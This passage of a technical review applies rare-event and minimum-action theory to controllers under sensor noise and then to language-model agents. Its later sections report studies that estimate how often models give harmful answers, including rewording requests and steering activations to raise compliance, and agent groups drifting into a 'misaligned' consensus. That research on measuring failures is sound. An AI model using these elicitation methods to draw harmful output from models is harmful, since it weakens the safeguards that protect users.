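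The study also classed four of the diffusion sampler's nine collisions as unavoidable, because preventing them would have required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, more than the truck can manage. It blamed the planner for the other five. But the required braking exceeded this limit only 0.23 seconds before impact on average. The scenario was survivable, since 2,000 random runs produced no collision. In the four "unavoidable" cases, the sensor errors therefore probably helped put the truck in a position where braking could no longer prevent a collision. Assigning blame would require checking whether a better planner could have avoided that position with the same faulty readings.

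### The missing direct test

Only two of the studies in the table below test a learned policy under observation errors, and neither uses gradient descent to minimise an action.

| Study | Learned policy | What the test disturbs | Search method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | No | Pilots' manoeuvres | Adaptive stress testing |
| Julian and colleagues | Yes | Camera images | Adaptive stress testing with worst-case patterns |
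| Delecki and colleagues (2023), lander | Yes | Sensor readings | Sampling with gradients |
| Delecki and colleagues (2024) | No | Torques or sensor readings | Diffusion sampling |
| Wang and colleagues (2025) | No | Sensor readings | Diffusion sampling |
| Dawson and colleagues, camera tasks | Yes | Wind, obstacles, other vehicles | Sampling with and without gradients |
| Warner and colleagues | No | Perceived position of a vehicle | Adaptive stress testing and diffusion sampling |

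A limited literature search in late 2026 returned eight papers, none of which minimises a Freidlin-Wentzell or Onsager-Machlup action through a trained policy under input noise. Guo and colleagues, Hiruta and colleagues, and *Computing Transition Pathways for the Study of Rare Events* use a neural network to compute paths through systems that contain no controller. *Embedding generalization within the learning dynamics* (2024) applies Freidlin-Wentzell theory to training, where the noise moves a network's parameters instead of its inputs.

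The search may have missed such a study. A control engineer could do the same calculation and call it trajectory optimisation, optimal control or falsification, and a search for the names of the two functionals would not find it. Dawson and Fan come close to such a study in one of their tests, in which a neural network plans how a robot arm should push an object. One of their comparison methods follows the gradient of the cost plus the log-density of seven uncertain quantities, which include measurement errors. If those quantities are normally distributed, this amounts to minimising a penalised action. But seven numbers describe the whole run, so there is no sequence of errors whose timing could matter.

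The missing experiment could use existing tools. The 2023 lander already has a learned policy, a noise distribution and gradients through the complete loop, so a minimiser could replace the sampler. Researchers could start the minimiser from many different disturbance trajectories, keep the failure with the smallest action, and compare it with failures from plain simulation. The other lander needed 520 processor-days to produce its 1,000 failures, which is about two days on a 256-core cluster. Repeating the experiment at several noise strengths could also show how weak the noise must be before simulated failures cluster around the computed path.

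## What happens when the noise model is wrong

The assumed distribution of sensor errors determines a disturbance trajectory's action, but not whether that trajectory makes the controller fail. If the noise model differs from the errors that occur in use, the search may assign the wrong probability to a real failure or miss a likelier one. Both can happen even when the model has the size of a typical error exactly right.

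### Errors that persist

In the lane-keeping example, keep the standard deviation of each camera error at 1 metre, but let glare or worn road markings make successive errors similar. A simple model is

nₖ₊₁ = r nₖ + √(1 − r²) wₖ₊₁,

where the w's are independent standard normal numbers. Successive errors have correlation r, errors m steps apart have correlation rᵐ, and the square root keeps the variance at 1. As before, an error m steps before the last contributes −0.1 × 0.9ᵐ times its size to the final offset. Adding up the contributions of all pairs of errors gives

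variance of x = 0.01 (1 + 0.9r) / ((1 − 0.81)(1 − 0.9r)).

For normal errors, the least action for reaching 1 metre is one over twice this variance.

| Correlation r | Standard deviation of x | Least action | Chance of being beyond 1 metre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.23 m | 9.5 | 6.5 in a million |
| 0.5 | 0.37 m | 3.6 | 0.36% |
| 0.9 | 0.71 m | 1.0 | 8% |
| Approaching 1 | 1 m | 0.5 | 16% |

Independent errors mostly cancel, but a persistent error causes the policy to steer the system off target. If the camera always places the car a metre too far to the left, the policy steers until the reading is zero, which leaves the car a metre to the right of centre.

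The likeliest route also changes. With a correlation of 0.9, the errors on the minimum-action path reach −1.21 about four steps before the end and then shrink to −1.05. An error of at least 1.21 in a given direction occurs about once in nine readings. The path computed for independent errors, which ends with an error of −1.9, still makes the car fail. But its action is 1.8 under the correlated law instead of 9.5, so it is a very poor guide to how often failures happen.

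### Errors with heavy tails

In this case the errors are again independent with variance 1, but large ones are more common. They follow either a Laplace distribution, whose tails fall exponentially, or a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, whose tails fall only as a power of the error's size. An error n adds n²/2 to the action if the noise is normal, √2 |n| if it is Laplace, and 2 ln(1 + n²) if it is Student-t. The table compares a single error of −10 at the last step with the gradual build-up that has the lowest action under normal noise.

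| Distribution | Action of one spike | Action of the build-up | Chance of being beyond 1 metre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 50 | 9.5 | 6.5 in a million |
| Laplace | 14.1 | 26.9 | 59 in a million |
| Student-t | 9.2 | 22.5 | 0.1% |

Doubling a normal error quadruples its contribution to the action, so a path with many moderate errors has a lower action than one with a single large error. Doubling a Laplace error only doubles its contribution, so the minimum-action path puts all the error into the last step, where it has the most influence. Doubling a large Student-t error adds only about 2.8 to the action. In the Student-t case, adding small errors in the same direction at the other steps lowers the action from 9.2 to 9.1.

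The minimum-action failure under Laplace errors is nevertheless untypical. In runs that reach exactly 1 metre, the last error averages only about −2.6, because many combinations of several large errors also reach 1 metre with little extra action. With Student-t errors, however, a single error supplies at least half a metre in most failures.

The two kinds of misspecification need different defences. An alarm for readings more than three standard deviations out would catch the spike but not the persistent errors. The steering limit of 5 centimetres per step from the earlier example would make a spike harmless, but it would not stop a constant bias, which would still move the car to the same resting place, only more slowly.

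In continuous time, the corresponding theory uses Lévy processes, which generalise Brownian motion by allowing jumps. The minimum-action method of Grafke and Vanden-Eijnden relies on the energy H, which here is ln E[exp(λ · step)]. With Laplace errors, H is finite only while the co-state λ stays below a certain size. With Student-t errors, H is infinite for every nonzero λ, so there are no co-state equations to solve. When jumps have power-law tails, a single jump usually carries the system out of its basin. The mean escape time then grows as a power of the inverse noise strength instead of exponentially, and it depends on the distance to the basin's edge rather than the height of the barrier.

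In the lane-keeping example, halving every error lowers the failure probability from 6.5 in a million to about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ if the errors are normally distributed, but only about tenfold, to one in 10,000, if they follow a Student-t distribution.

Heavy tails are common in satellite navigation, where engineers have studied sensor errors for decades. *Cauchy-Gaussian Overbound for Heavy-Tailed GNSS Measurement Errors* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that they are typical of errors in satellite orbits and clocks, and of errors caused by signals that reach the receiver by more than one path. Errors beyond two or three standard deviations occur more often than a bell curve predicts, but the middle of the distribution can still look normal, so an engineer who checks only the middle could easily accept the wrong model.

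### Whether a cautious specification bounds the risk

In the truck study, Warner and colleagues treat their normal distribution as an upper bound instead of measuring the sensor. They argue that a sensor that meets the specification produces errors no larger than those in the simulation, so the truck should be at least as safe with it. They compute the log-probability of a run by adding the log-probabilities of its steps, which treats the errors as independent over time.

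The lane-keeping example contradicts the argument. With a better camera, whose errors are half as large but have a correlation of 0.9, the car's standard deviation is 0.35 metres and its failure probability is 0.24%, about 360 times as high as with the worse camera. Errors of half the size cause more failures once their correlation exceeds two thirds. Independent Student-t errors of half the size also cause failures about 16 times as often.

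A specification can bound the failure probability if it allows for persistent errors. In this loop the weights 0.1 × 0.9ᵐ add up to 1, so the car's standard deviation cannot exceed the camera's, whatever the correlation. Normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of at most 0.23 metres would therefore keep the failure probability at or below 6.5 in a million. Meeting that limit would require a camera more than four times as accurate. There is no such guarantee for a nonlinear policy, and some systems fail without noise but work with it, as Breitung's corrected example did.

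Navigation engineers use a rigorous version of the upper-bound argument, called overbounding. A distribution overbounds the true errors if it gives at least as much probability to errors beyond any given size, in either direction. As Li and colleagues explain, DeCleene proved in 2000 that the bound still holds when independent errors are added, if the true and overbounding distributions are both symmetric about zero and have a single peak. Since the car's offset is a weighted sum of errors, this result would justify applying the truck study's reasoning to the lane-keeping loop if the errors met those conditions.

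No normal distribution overbounds Laplace or Student-t errors, because its tails eventually fall faster than theirs. In practice, engineers choose a spread large enough to cover the recorded errors, which makes the bound loose in the middle. Li and colleagues instead use a sharper-peaked Cauchy distribution for the middle and a normal distribution for the tails. In their tests on symmetric errors, this reduced the vertical protection level, the error margin that an aircraft must allow for, by about 15% on average compared with a single normal bound. For asymmetric errors, the reduction was 47% compared with the best-known normal method.

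However, overbounding each reading separately does not account for how errors persist from one reading to the next. *Tight Bounds for Uncertain Time-Correlated Errors with Gauss-Markov Structure* (García Crespillo, Joerger and Langel, 2020) notes that this method suits estimates made from a single moment's data but does not directly apply to systems that combine readings over time, as every closed loop does. *Integrity and Credibility in Navigation* (2026) likewise warns that calculating the risk of a whole operation from the risk at one moment requires accounting for dependence over time, and that a risk calculated from a model is not necessarily the actual risk.

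### Models fitted to recorded errors

The obvious remedy is to measure the errors. A perception error model takes the true positions of surrounding objects and returns what the vehicle's sensors and software would report, including mistakes. Engineers fit the model to recordings and use it in a simulator in place of the sensors. How useful it is for a minimum-action search depends on how it relates errors at one moment to errors at the next.

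*Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2022) gives an example of how much the assumption of independent errors matters. Suppose a detector finds an obstacle in 99% of images, processes 20 images per second, and must miss the obstacle for a full second to cause a crash. If the misses are independent, the probability is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. If the detector still misses 1% of images overall, but each miss has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the probability of 20 misses in a row is 0.01 × 0.9¹⁹, or about one in 740.

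Their own model is a small neural network trained on 37,498 labelled obstacles from real traffic images. It computes the chance of a miss from the obstacle's type, position, rotation and visibility, but not from whether the detector missed the obstacle in the previous image. For a car that must brake behind another, importance sampling with this model gave a crash probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵. They assume that the error model is well calibrated, but a model can have the right miss rate for each image and still be wrong about long runs of misses. *The missing link* (2021), on safety arguments for perception software, therefore requires an explicit link between the error rate per image and the rate of dangerous sequences. This link may change with conditions such as rain.

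In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) simulate missed detections with a two-state Markov chain, in which an object is either detected or missed. This lets them set the fraction of time in each state independently of the average length of a gap in detection, which they set as high as 10 seconds.

Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues later fitted such chains to nuScenes, a public set of 1,000 real 20-second driving scenes (*PEM*, 2023). They ran the recordings through the open-source Apollo driving software and compared its output with human annotations. Each combination of distance, direction and visibility has its own chain and its own normal distribution of position errors. In 500 simulated encounters with a jaywalking pedestrian, a car using only the camera model came within a metre of the pedestrian 99.2%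 of the time, while a car using the lidar (laser-ranging) model never came that close.

In this model, the chance of a missed detection depends on earlier steps, but position errors are drawn independently at each step. The truck study makes the same independence assumption, although here the spreads of the errors come from data. The model also leaves out false positives, which are objects that the software reports but that do not exist.

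*Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) provides evidence that errors in predicting where vehicles will go can persist. In three real-world datasets, these errors alternated between a low-error mode and a high-error mode that lasted several steps, typically in dense traffic or when something blocked the view. This shows only that sensor errors could plausibly persist too. Some sensor models include such persistence. The review *Data-driven Camera and Lidar Simulation Models for Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes one in which a hidden mode and earlier errors help determine the next error in a tracked object's position along the road.

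Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2024), in *EMPERROR*, compared several distributions with the real errors of three camera-based detectors. In this comparison, context mattered more than the shape of the distribution's tail. They scored each model by how far its error curves lay from the detector's, so lower is better. For DETR3D's position errors, a single normal distribution for each type of object scored 0.479. Letting the normal distribution depend on the individual object reduced this to 0.116, and replacing it with a heavier-tailed Student-t distribution made almost no difference (0.117). Their own generative network, which takes the whole scene into account, scored 0.053. It can reproduce errors that neighbouring objects share, such as the same wrong orientation for a row of parked cars.

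They then used gradients to search the network's normally distributed latent variables for errors that made a learned planner collide. The objective penalised improbable latent values, so it resembles a penalised action with a fitted noise distribution. The search kept every latent variable within three standard deviations of its mean and raised the collision rate for one detector from 3.36% to 6.20%. The errors that caused collisions were no larger overall than the detector's ordinary errors. However, the search altered the planner's input at one moment and checked the resulting three-second plan, so it did not show how errors would build up in a closed loop.

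Fitted models are also limited by their data. The nuScenes scenes total less than six hours, with human annotations only twice a second. An error pattern that occurs once in a million frames would probably not appear in them, so its probability is an extrapolation. The annotations can also be wrong. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that the boxes drawn around moving objects are systematically displaced along the direction of travel, forwards in one dataset and backwards in two others. A model fitted to such data would include the annotators' bias as if it came from the sensor.

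One check that needs no fitted distribution is to multiply each error in a recorded stretch by the corresponding error on the minimum-action path, add up the products, and divide by the path's length (√19 in the lane-keeping example). If the errors are independent with variance 1, the results across many stretches have a standard deviation of 1. With a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation would be about 3.1. A few hundred well-separated stretches would easily reveal the difference, but they could not show how the tails behave.

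### Adding the noise's memory to the state

Once an engineer has a model of the persistence, the search needs little change. In the lane-keeping example, the engineer adds the camera's current error nₖ to the state, alongside the car's offset. The disturbance is now w, which is independent from step to step, and the action is ½ Σ wₖ². This gives the least action of 1.0 for a correlation of 0.9. The noise now directly enters only one of the two state variables, but minimisation over disturbances already handles this degenerate case. The engineer can add a hidden mode such as "dense traffic" in the same way and include the logarithm of each switching probability in the action.

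This calculation requires a value for the noise correlation. If only a range is known, one can minimise the action over the noise laws in that range as well as over the path. In the lane-keeping example, the worst case is the longest correlation time in the range, because the car responds most strongly to slow errors. A robot that overreacts to errors at its stride frequency could have a different worst case.

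García Crespillo and colleagues solve a related problem for linear estimators such as the Kalman filter, which combine readings over time. They consider errors of variance σ² whose correlation falls as exp(−t/τ), where the memory τ lies somewhere between τ_min and τ_max. Assuming the longest memory isn't always safe, because slow errors have more power at low frequencies but less at high ones. They therefore look for a single model of the same type whose power is at least as large at every frequency. The tightest such model has

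memory √(τ_min τ_max) and variance σ² √(τ_max/τ_min).

Suppose the camera's memory is between 5 and 20 steps. The bounding model has a memory of 10 steps and twice the variance, and it gives a failure probability of 16%, compared with 11% for the worst law in the range. If the memory could be anywhere from 1 to 100 steps, the bounding model would need ten times the variance. The guarantee covers the variance of a linear system's output, so it doesn't extend to a neural network that responds differently to large and small errors.

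### Bounds under a limited divergence

Another approach makes no assumption about the form of the true noise law, only about its distance from the model. Let L be the probability density of a disturbance trajectory under the true law divided by its density under the model. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the average of ln L under the true law. If the model's failure probability is p and the divergence is at most η, the largest possible true probability q satisfies

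q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) = η.

If the failure probability under the assumed noise model is p = 6.5 in a million, a noise law with a divergence of η = 0.1 from that model can raise it to q = 1.5%. Even if p were one in a trillion, the same divergence would allow a failure probability of 0.47%. The divergence is an average over trajectories, and rare trajectories contribute little to it, so a law can make failures vastly more common while hardly changing its divergence.

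Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events*, therefore limit the Rényi divergences, which depend on averages of powers of L. They build on a bound from *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Renyi divergence* (2013), which for a failure event amounts to

q ≤ p^(1 − 1/α) × (E[L^α])^(1/α),

where the average is over the model's noise and α is any number above 1. The higher the order α at which one can control the average, the closer the bound's exponent is to that of p itself.

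For example, suppose each of the last 50 camera errors has an unmodelled bias of −0.063 metres. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is 50 × 0.063²/2, or 0.1, so the Kullback-Leibler bound on the failure probability is the 1.5% found above. The true failure probability is about 22 in a million. The Rényi bound, with the best choice of α, is 52 in a million, and it also covers every other pattern of biases with the same sum of squares. The most harmful pattern follows the minimum-action path and gives a failure probability of 46 in a million, so the Rényi bound is close to the best possible for such biases.

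The bound is much less useful for persistent errors. Rényi divergences add up over independent steps, as *Robust bounds and optimization at the large deviations scale for queueing models* (2020) explains, so the bound loosens as the run gets longer. If the same bias lasted for 500 steps, the true failure probability would hardly change, but the bound would rise to 0.24%. *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (2018) notes that the bound becomes trivial when the true law is too far from the model. In the lane-keeping example, the Kullback-Leibler bound reaches 100% at a divergence of 11.9. Over 50 steps, errors with a correlation of only about 0.62 diverge that much from independent errors. An engineer who suspects persistence should therefore include it in the model and use the divergence only for the remaining uncertainty.

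Heavy tails cause a different problem. If the model is normal and the true errors are Laplace or Student-t, the average of L^α is infinite for every α above 1 and the bound gives no information, so the model must have heavy tails from the start. Birrell and colleagues show how to choose a set of alternative laws according to how far their tails may depart from the model's, and treat that choice as the design of a stress test. Their example uses 124 battery lifetimes, which include too few unusually early failures to determine how large a departure the test should allow.

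## Applying the idea to language-model agents

A language model is a controller, and the distribution of part of its noise is known exactly. It writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws the next token at random from those probabilities. A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools. It can run a program, search the web or edit a file by writing text, and it receives the result as more text.

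### State, noise and path for text

The state of an agent is all the text so far, together with the condition of the files and programs it can change. The noise is the random draw of each token, and the path is the resulting sequence. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, write the probability of a text as the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given everything before it. The discrete action is therefore

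−ln p(x₁) − ln p(x₂ | x₁) − ln p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) − …

Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 have an action of 2.4, which is the sum of their negative natural log probabilities. This formula does not assume normally distributed errors or short time steps.

The limit of weak noise also has a counterpart in language models. Sampling software divides the model's raw score for each token by a temperature T before turning the scores into probabilities. As T goes to zero, the probability of picking the token with the highest score goes to one. If the highest score is z_max and another token has score z, then T times that token's action tends to z_max − z. The sum of these gaps works like the Freidlin-Wentzell action. The studies of rare text below use a temperature of 1, at which the noise is not weak.

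The methods for finding the minimum are harder to apply to language-model agents. A camera error can grow by 1%, but a token can only change into a different token, so the action has no gradient with respect to the text. Trying every text is also impossible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of 100 tokens. There is also no obvious benign regime, because the text only gets longer and the exact state never recurs. One has to group many different texts under a description such as "still working on the task in the usual way".

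The most likely text is often atypical as well. Suppose that at every step one token has probability 0.6 and forty others have 0.01 each. The most likely text of 100 tokens uses the 0.6 token at every step and has an action of 51. A typical text uses a less likely token at about 40 steps and has an action of about 215. The same failure can also be worded in very many ways, so the probability of any one wording is a poor guide to how often the failure occurs. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, point out that an earlier forecasting method used the probability of a single hand-written harmful text as a stand-in for the probability of harm. They estimate the total probability of harm instead.

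### Sampling noise and everything else

Angell and colleagues gave five models 313 harmful requests and used another model to judge the answers. Without sampling noise, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 answers to each request at a temperature of 1, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Sampling noise alone can therefore cause failures that don't occur without it.

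They estimated small probabilities with importance sampling. They drew samples from the same model after adding a vector to its internal activations, which made it more likely to comply. This needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain simulation.

The wording of the request often mattered more than the sampling noise. Another model reworded 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target. For one request, the worst of the 25 wordings raised Llama's estimated probability of a harmful answer from 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.28, equivalent to removing 14.6 units of action. The lower figure is uncertain because 10,000 plain samples are far too few to check it.

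An agent's full action thus has two parts. The first comes from the model's own token probabilities and is exact. The second should be the sum of the log-probabilities of everything the agent receives, including user messages, web pages and error reports from programs. Nobody knows the distribution of these inputs, and messages that an attacker chooses deliberately aren't noise. Angell and colleagues show how to extend their method to conversations, but the extension needs a simulated user to supply the replies. Any error in that simulation misspecifies the noise model, just as a wrong assumption about a camera would.

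*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) instead draws the inputs at random and has the model always pick its top token. This is closer to a policy acting on noisy camera images. The resulting probability depends on the input distribution the tester chooses.

### Cutting and regenerating text

Sampling can explore rare texts without a gradient. Dorman and colleagues adapted transition path sampling, which chemists developed to study rare molecular events. For a text of fixed length, its "shooting move" works as follows:

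1. Start with a complete text and choose a random place to cut it.
2. Keep everything before the cut and let the model write the rest again.
3. Compute a score φ for the new text, such as how hard it is to read.
4. Accept the new text with probability min(1, exp(−λ(φ_new − φ_old))). Otherwise keep the old one.
5. Repeat many times.

The number λ sets the direction and strength of the bias. With λ = −1, the sampler always accepts a text with a higher score, but accepts a drop from 9 to 7 only 13.5% of the time. After enough repetitions, each text appears in proportion to its probability under the model times exp(−λφ). The model's probabilities cancel out of the acceptance rule because the proposals are also sampled from the model. The method therefore works without access to the model's weights, as long as the model can continue a given text.

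The test model was TinyStories-8M, a network with about 8 million parameters that writes children's stories. All the texts were 100-token continuations of the same opening. The first score was the automated readability index, which estimates the age a reader needs to be and rises with word and sentence length. Difficult prose counts as unwanted behaviour for a model trained on simple stories. The second score was the log-probability of the text, which is the negative of its action.

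For each score, Dorman and colleagues compared the method with plain sampling, generating about 400 million tokens with each. Plain sampling produced 4.2 million texts, so it could hardly detect anything rarer than one in a few million. The biased sampler strengthened λ in ten stages, and a reweighting formula then removed the bias. This gave estimates of probability densities orders of magnitude smaller than plain sampling could reach, with much narrower confidence intervals relative to the estimates. The estimates in the far tails were still rough. Doubling the number of steps changed some of them by nearly their full size, so Dorman and colleagues trust only their order of magnitude.

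Some of the hardest texts to read were ones to which the model assigned high probability. One introduces a friend called "Trurururu" and then repeats "ru" dozens of times. Presumably each repetition makes the next more likely, so the loop sustains itself. A search for the least-action failure could easily return a text like this, although none appeared among the typical texts. Runs also seem to leave the loop seldom, but the study did not measure how often they enter or leave it.

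Using the same move on an agent would be harder. Someone would have to restore every file and program to its state at the cut before the agent could continue. When a run is long, an early cut also discards most of the rare behaviour the sampler has found. The score also has to change gradually as a run approaches failure, but many failures of interest either happen or don't.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) addresses the last problem with a method that also comes from physics. The researchers generate many texts at once, pausing at checkpoints to sort the unfinished texts into groups. They then copy texts in thinly populated groups and remove some from crowded ones, adjusting each text's weight so that the final estimate is unbiased. Ideally, they would sort by ψ, the probability that an unfinished text will end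 in the rare event. Since ψ is unknown, they sort by the model's internal activations at first and by the score later.

In one test, a small model continued a story with toxic content about once in 81,000 runs. Sorting by activations first made the method about twice as efficient as plain sampling, while sorting by the toxicity score alone made it less than half as efficient. This suggests that the activations contain some warning of the failure before the text does. But even in the best version, with 14,336 samples per estimate, the standard deviation of the estimates was larger than the probability itself.

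### A stochastic equation for hidden states

A language model's internal activations, or hidden states, are continuous, so a drift-and-diffusion model might apply to them again. In *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, Carson and Reisizadeh (2025) recorded the final-layer activations at the end of each sentence while eight models reasoned through benchmark questions. This gave about 9,800 trajectories and 40,000 sentence-to-sentence transitions. They then kept the 40 directions in which the activations varied most, which accounted for about half of the variance.

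A single linear rule for predicting the next state from the present one explained 51% of the variance (R² = 0.51). Its errors fell into clusters, and no single normal or Laplace distribution fitted their sizes. Carson and Reisizadeh therefore fitted a model that switches randomly between four hidden regimes, each with its own linear drift and normal noise. On new trajectories it had an R² of 0.68, although a later comparison in the same paper gives 0.74 for the full model. A version fitted to Llama-2-70B's answers to mathematics problems had an R² of 0.73 on Llama-2-70B but only 0.48 on Mistral-7B's answers to the same kind of problem.

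The paper suggests that some regimes represent "misaligned states" or failure loops. This is an interpretation of clusters in the prediction errors, since the fit used no information about whether the reasoning was right or safe. The paper uses the double well only as an analogy for why clusters might form, and it includes no measurement of a barrier between the regimes.

One could compute a minimum-action path in the fitted model. Each step would add three terms to the action: half the squared prediction error scaled by the regime's covariance, half the logarithm of that covariance's determinant, and the negative logarithm of the probability of the regime switch. The path would omit the half of the variance that lies outside the 40 directions, and it might pass through activations that no text can produce. The next sentence also depends on all the earlier text, but the fitted model uses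 only one vector and a regime label.

The fitted noise includes everything that the linear rules fail to predict, such as differences between questions, so it is not the same as the language model's sampling noise. Some of it would remain even if the language model always picked its top token. A path with a low action in the fitted model could therefore be very improbable for the language model itself. Checking this would require finding a text that follows the path and multiplying its token probabilities.

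A second experiment comes closer to showing two stable states. Carson and Reisizadeh had Llama-2-70B and Gemma-7B reason for about 50 sentences on topics such as vaccination, and inserted misleading prompts in some runs. They repeatedly measured how strongly the model affirmed a false claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. Runs tended to stay near 0 or move sharply towards 1. A three-regime version of the fitted model correctly predicted the final side in 88% of Llama's runs, compared with 68% for a standard recurrent network. But the inserted prompts caused the sharp shifts, and simulations without the prompts did not reproduce them. The experiment therefore shows the effect of misleading prompts but doesn't measure how often sampling noise alone would move a run from one state to the other.

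### Looking for a barrier

Treating an agent's failure as an escape would require evidence that runs in the benign basin return to normal after small departures, that runs stay in the failure basin once they enter it, and that ψ, the probability of ending in failure, rises steeply from near 0 to near 1 at the barrier between the two. None of the single-agent studies described here has measured all three. One obstacle, as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains, is that ordinary runs contain too few failures to train a model of ψ.

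Song, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents*, fitted a potential to the steps of agents that repeatedly revise a word or a formula. Their "action" is the average of exp(−β(V(f) − V(g))/2) over steps from state f to state g. It measures how badly a candidate potential V fits the recorded steps, not how unlikely a path is. Having found the best V, they checked for detailed balance by testing whether

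ln [P(f → g) / P(g → f)] = β(V(f) − V(g)).

If this rule held for an agent with a failure set, the most likely path to failure would be a recovery path in reverse, and the string method could find it. For an agent that fits formulas to data, the two sides of the rule had a correlation of 0.92. For four word and number tasks, the correlations were between 0.58 and 0.84, compared with 0.37 and 0.43 for two control agents whose states had no meaning. Simulated agents that obeyed the rule exactly would have scored between 0.88 and 1.00 on the same tasks, so the rule is only approximate for some of the tasks.

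The correlation also uses only pairs of states that the agent moved between in both directions, so it leaves out irreversible steps such as sending an email. Song and colleagues warn that their description may not hold when states involve heavy tool use. They did not define a failure set or measure a barrier, and a state with a low potential was not necessarily a better answer.

Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, studied failures in a benchmark where 22 models each attempted 108 tasks three times. For 515 combinations of model and task, some attempts succeeded and others failed. Lee defined the usual course of a task as the set of tools used in more than half of the successful runs by other model families. On a scale from 0 to 1, overlap with this set was 0.06 lower on average for failed runs than for successful ones. Lee detected no difference in the first half of a run. The baseline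 chance of a call to an unusual tool was 18.1%, and it rose by 22.7 percentage points when the previous call was also to an unusual tool.

These numbers imply that an unusual call is followed by another about 41% of the time and by a return to the usual tools the other 59%. If only the previous call matters, the effect of one detour shrinks to about 1 percentage point after three calls. Lee describes this as self-reinforcing drift, but it resembles noise with a short memory more than a move over a barrier into a second basin. The effect was not much larger in failed runs (24.7 points) than in successful ones (20.7 points). The late difference in tools could be partly a result of failure, because an agent already in trouble may try other tools. These agents also failed in one or two of every three runs, which is far too often for a theory of weak noise to apply.

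Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, found a much sharper change, but task difficulty caused it. Their agent kept a written record of a simulated world, and they compared this record with the true state at every step. In a puzzle about moving objects, Claude Haiku 4.5 always succeeded with 5 things to track and never with 20 or more. In failed runs near the boundary between success and failure, the record usually became unreliable before the first invalid action, typically two steps earlier. The main experiment ran at temperature 0, which removes nearly all sampling noise. Beyond the boundary, the agent fails even without noise, so there is no escape path to compute.

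The clearest evidence of two basins concerns groups of agents. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, simulated 50 copies of a model choosing between two opinions. At each step, one randomly chosen agent sees what the others think and states its opinion again. Let m be the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the probability of choosing the first opinion nearly always followed

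P(m) = ½ [1 + tanh(β(m + h))],

where β measures conformity and h the model's own preference.

With Gemma 3 27B and one pair of opinions, groups that started evenly split always moved towards the model's preferred opinion. When 90% started with the other opinion, virtually all groups kept it. When 70% did, some groups moved to one opinion and some to the other, so the starting point was near the barrier and chance decided the outcome. De Marzo and colleagues call consensus on the unpreferred opinion "misaligned", although it need not be harmful.

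This system is simple enough to have a quasipotential that one can write down. For N agents it is, up to a constant,

V(m) = N [m artanh(m) + ½ ln(1 − m²) − ½βm² − βhm].

For illustrative values of β = 1.5, h = 0.05 and 50 agents, the least action is 9.3 for leaving the preferred consensus and 2.9 for returning to it. Both numbers double with 100 agents, because individual random choices average out in a larger group. Group size thus sets the strength of the noise, and the mean time before the group switches consensus should grow exponentially with the number of agents.

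De Marzo and colleagues forced a group of 50 agents to switch to a new consensus by adding 35 agents that never changed their opinion. The group kept the new consensus after the researchers removed the 35. This confirms that both states are stable, but it doesn't test how long sampling noise alone would take to cause the switch.
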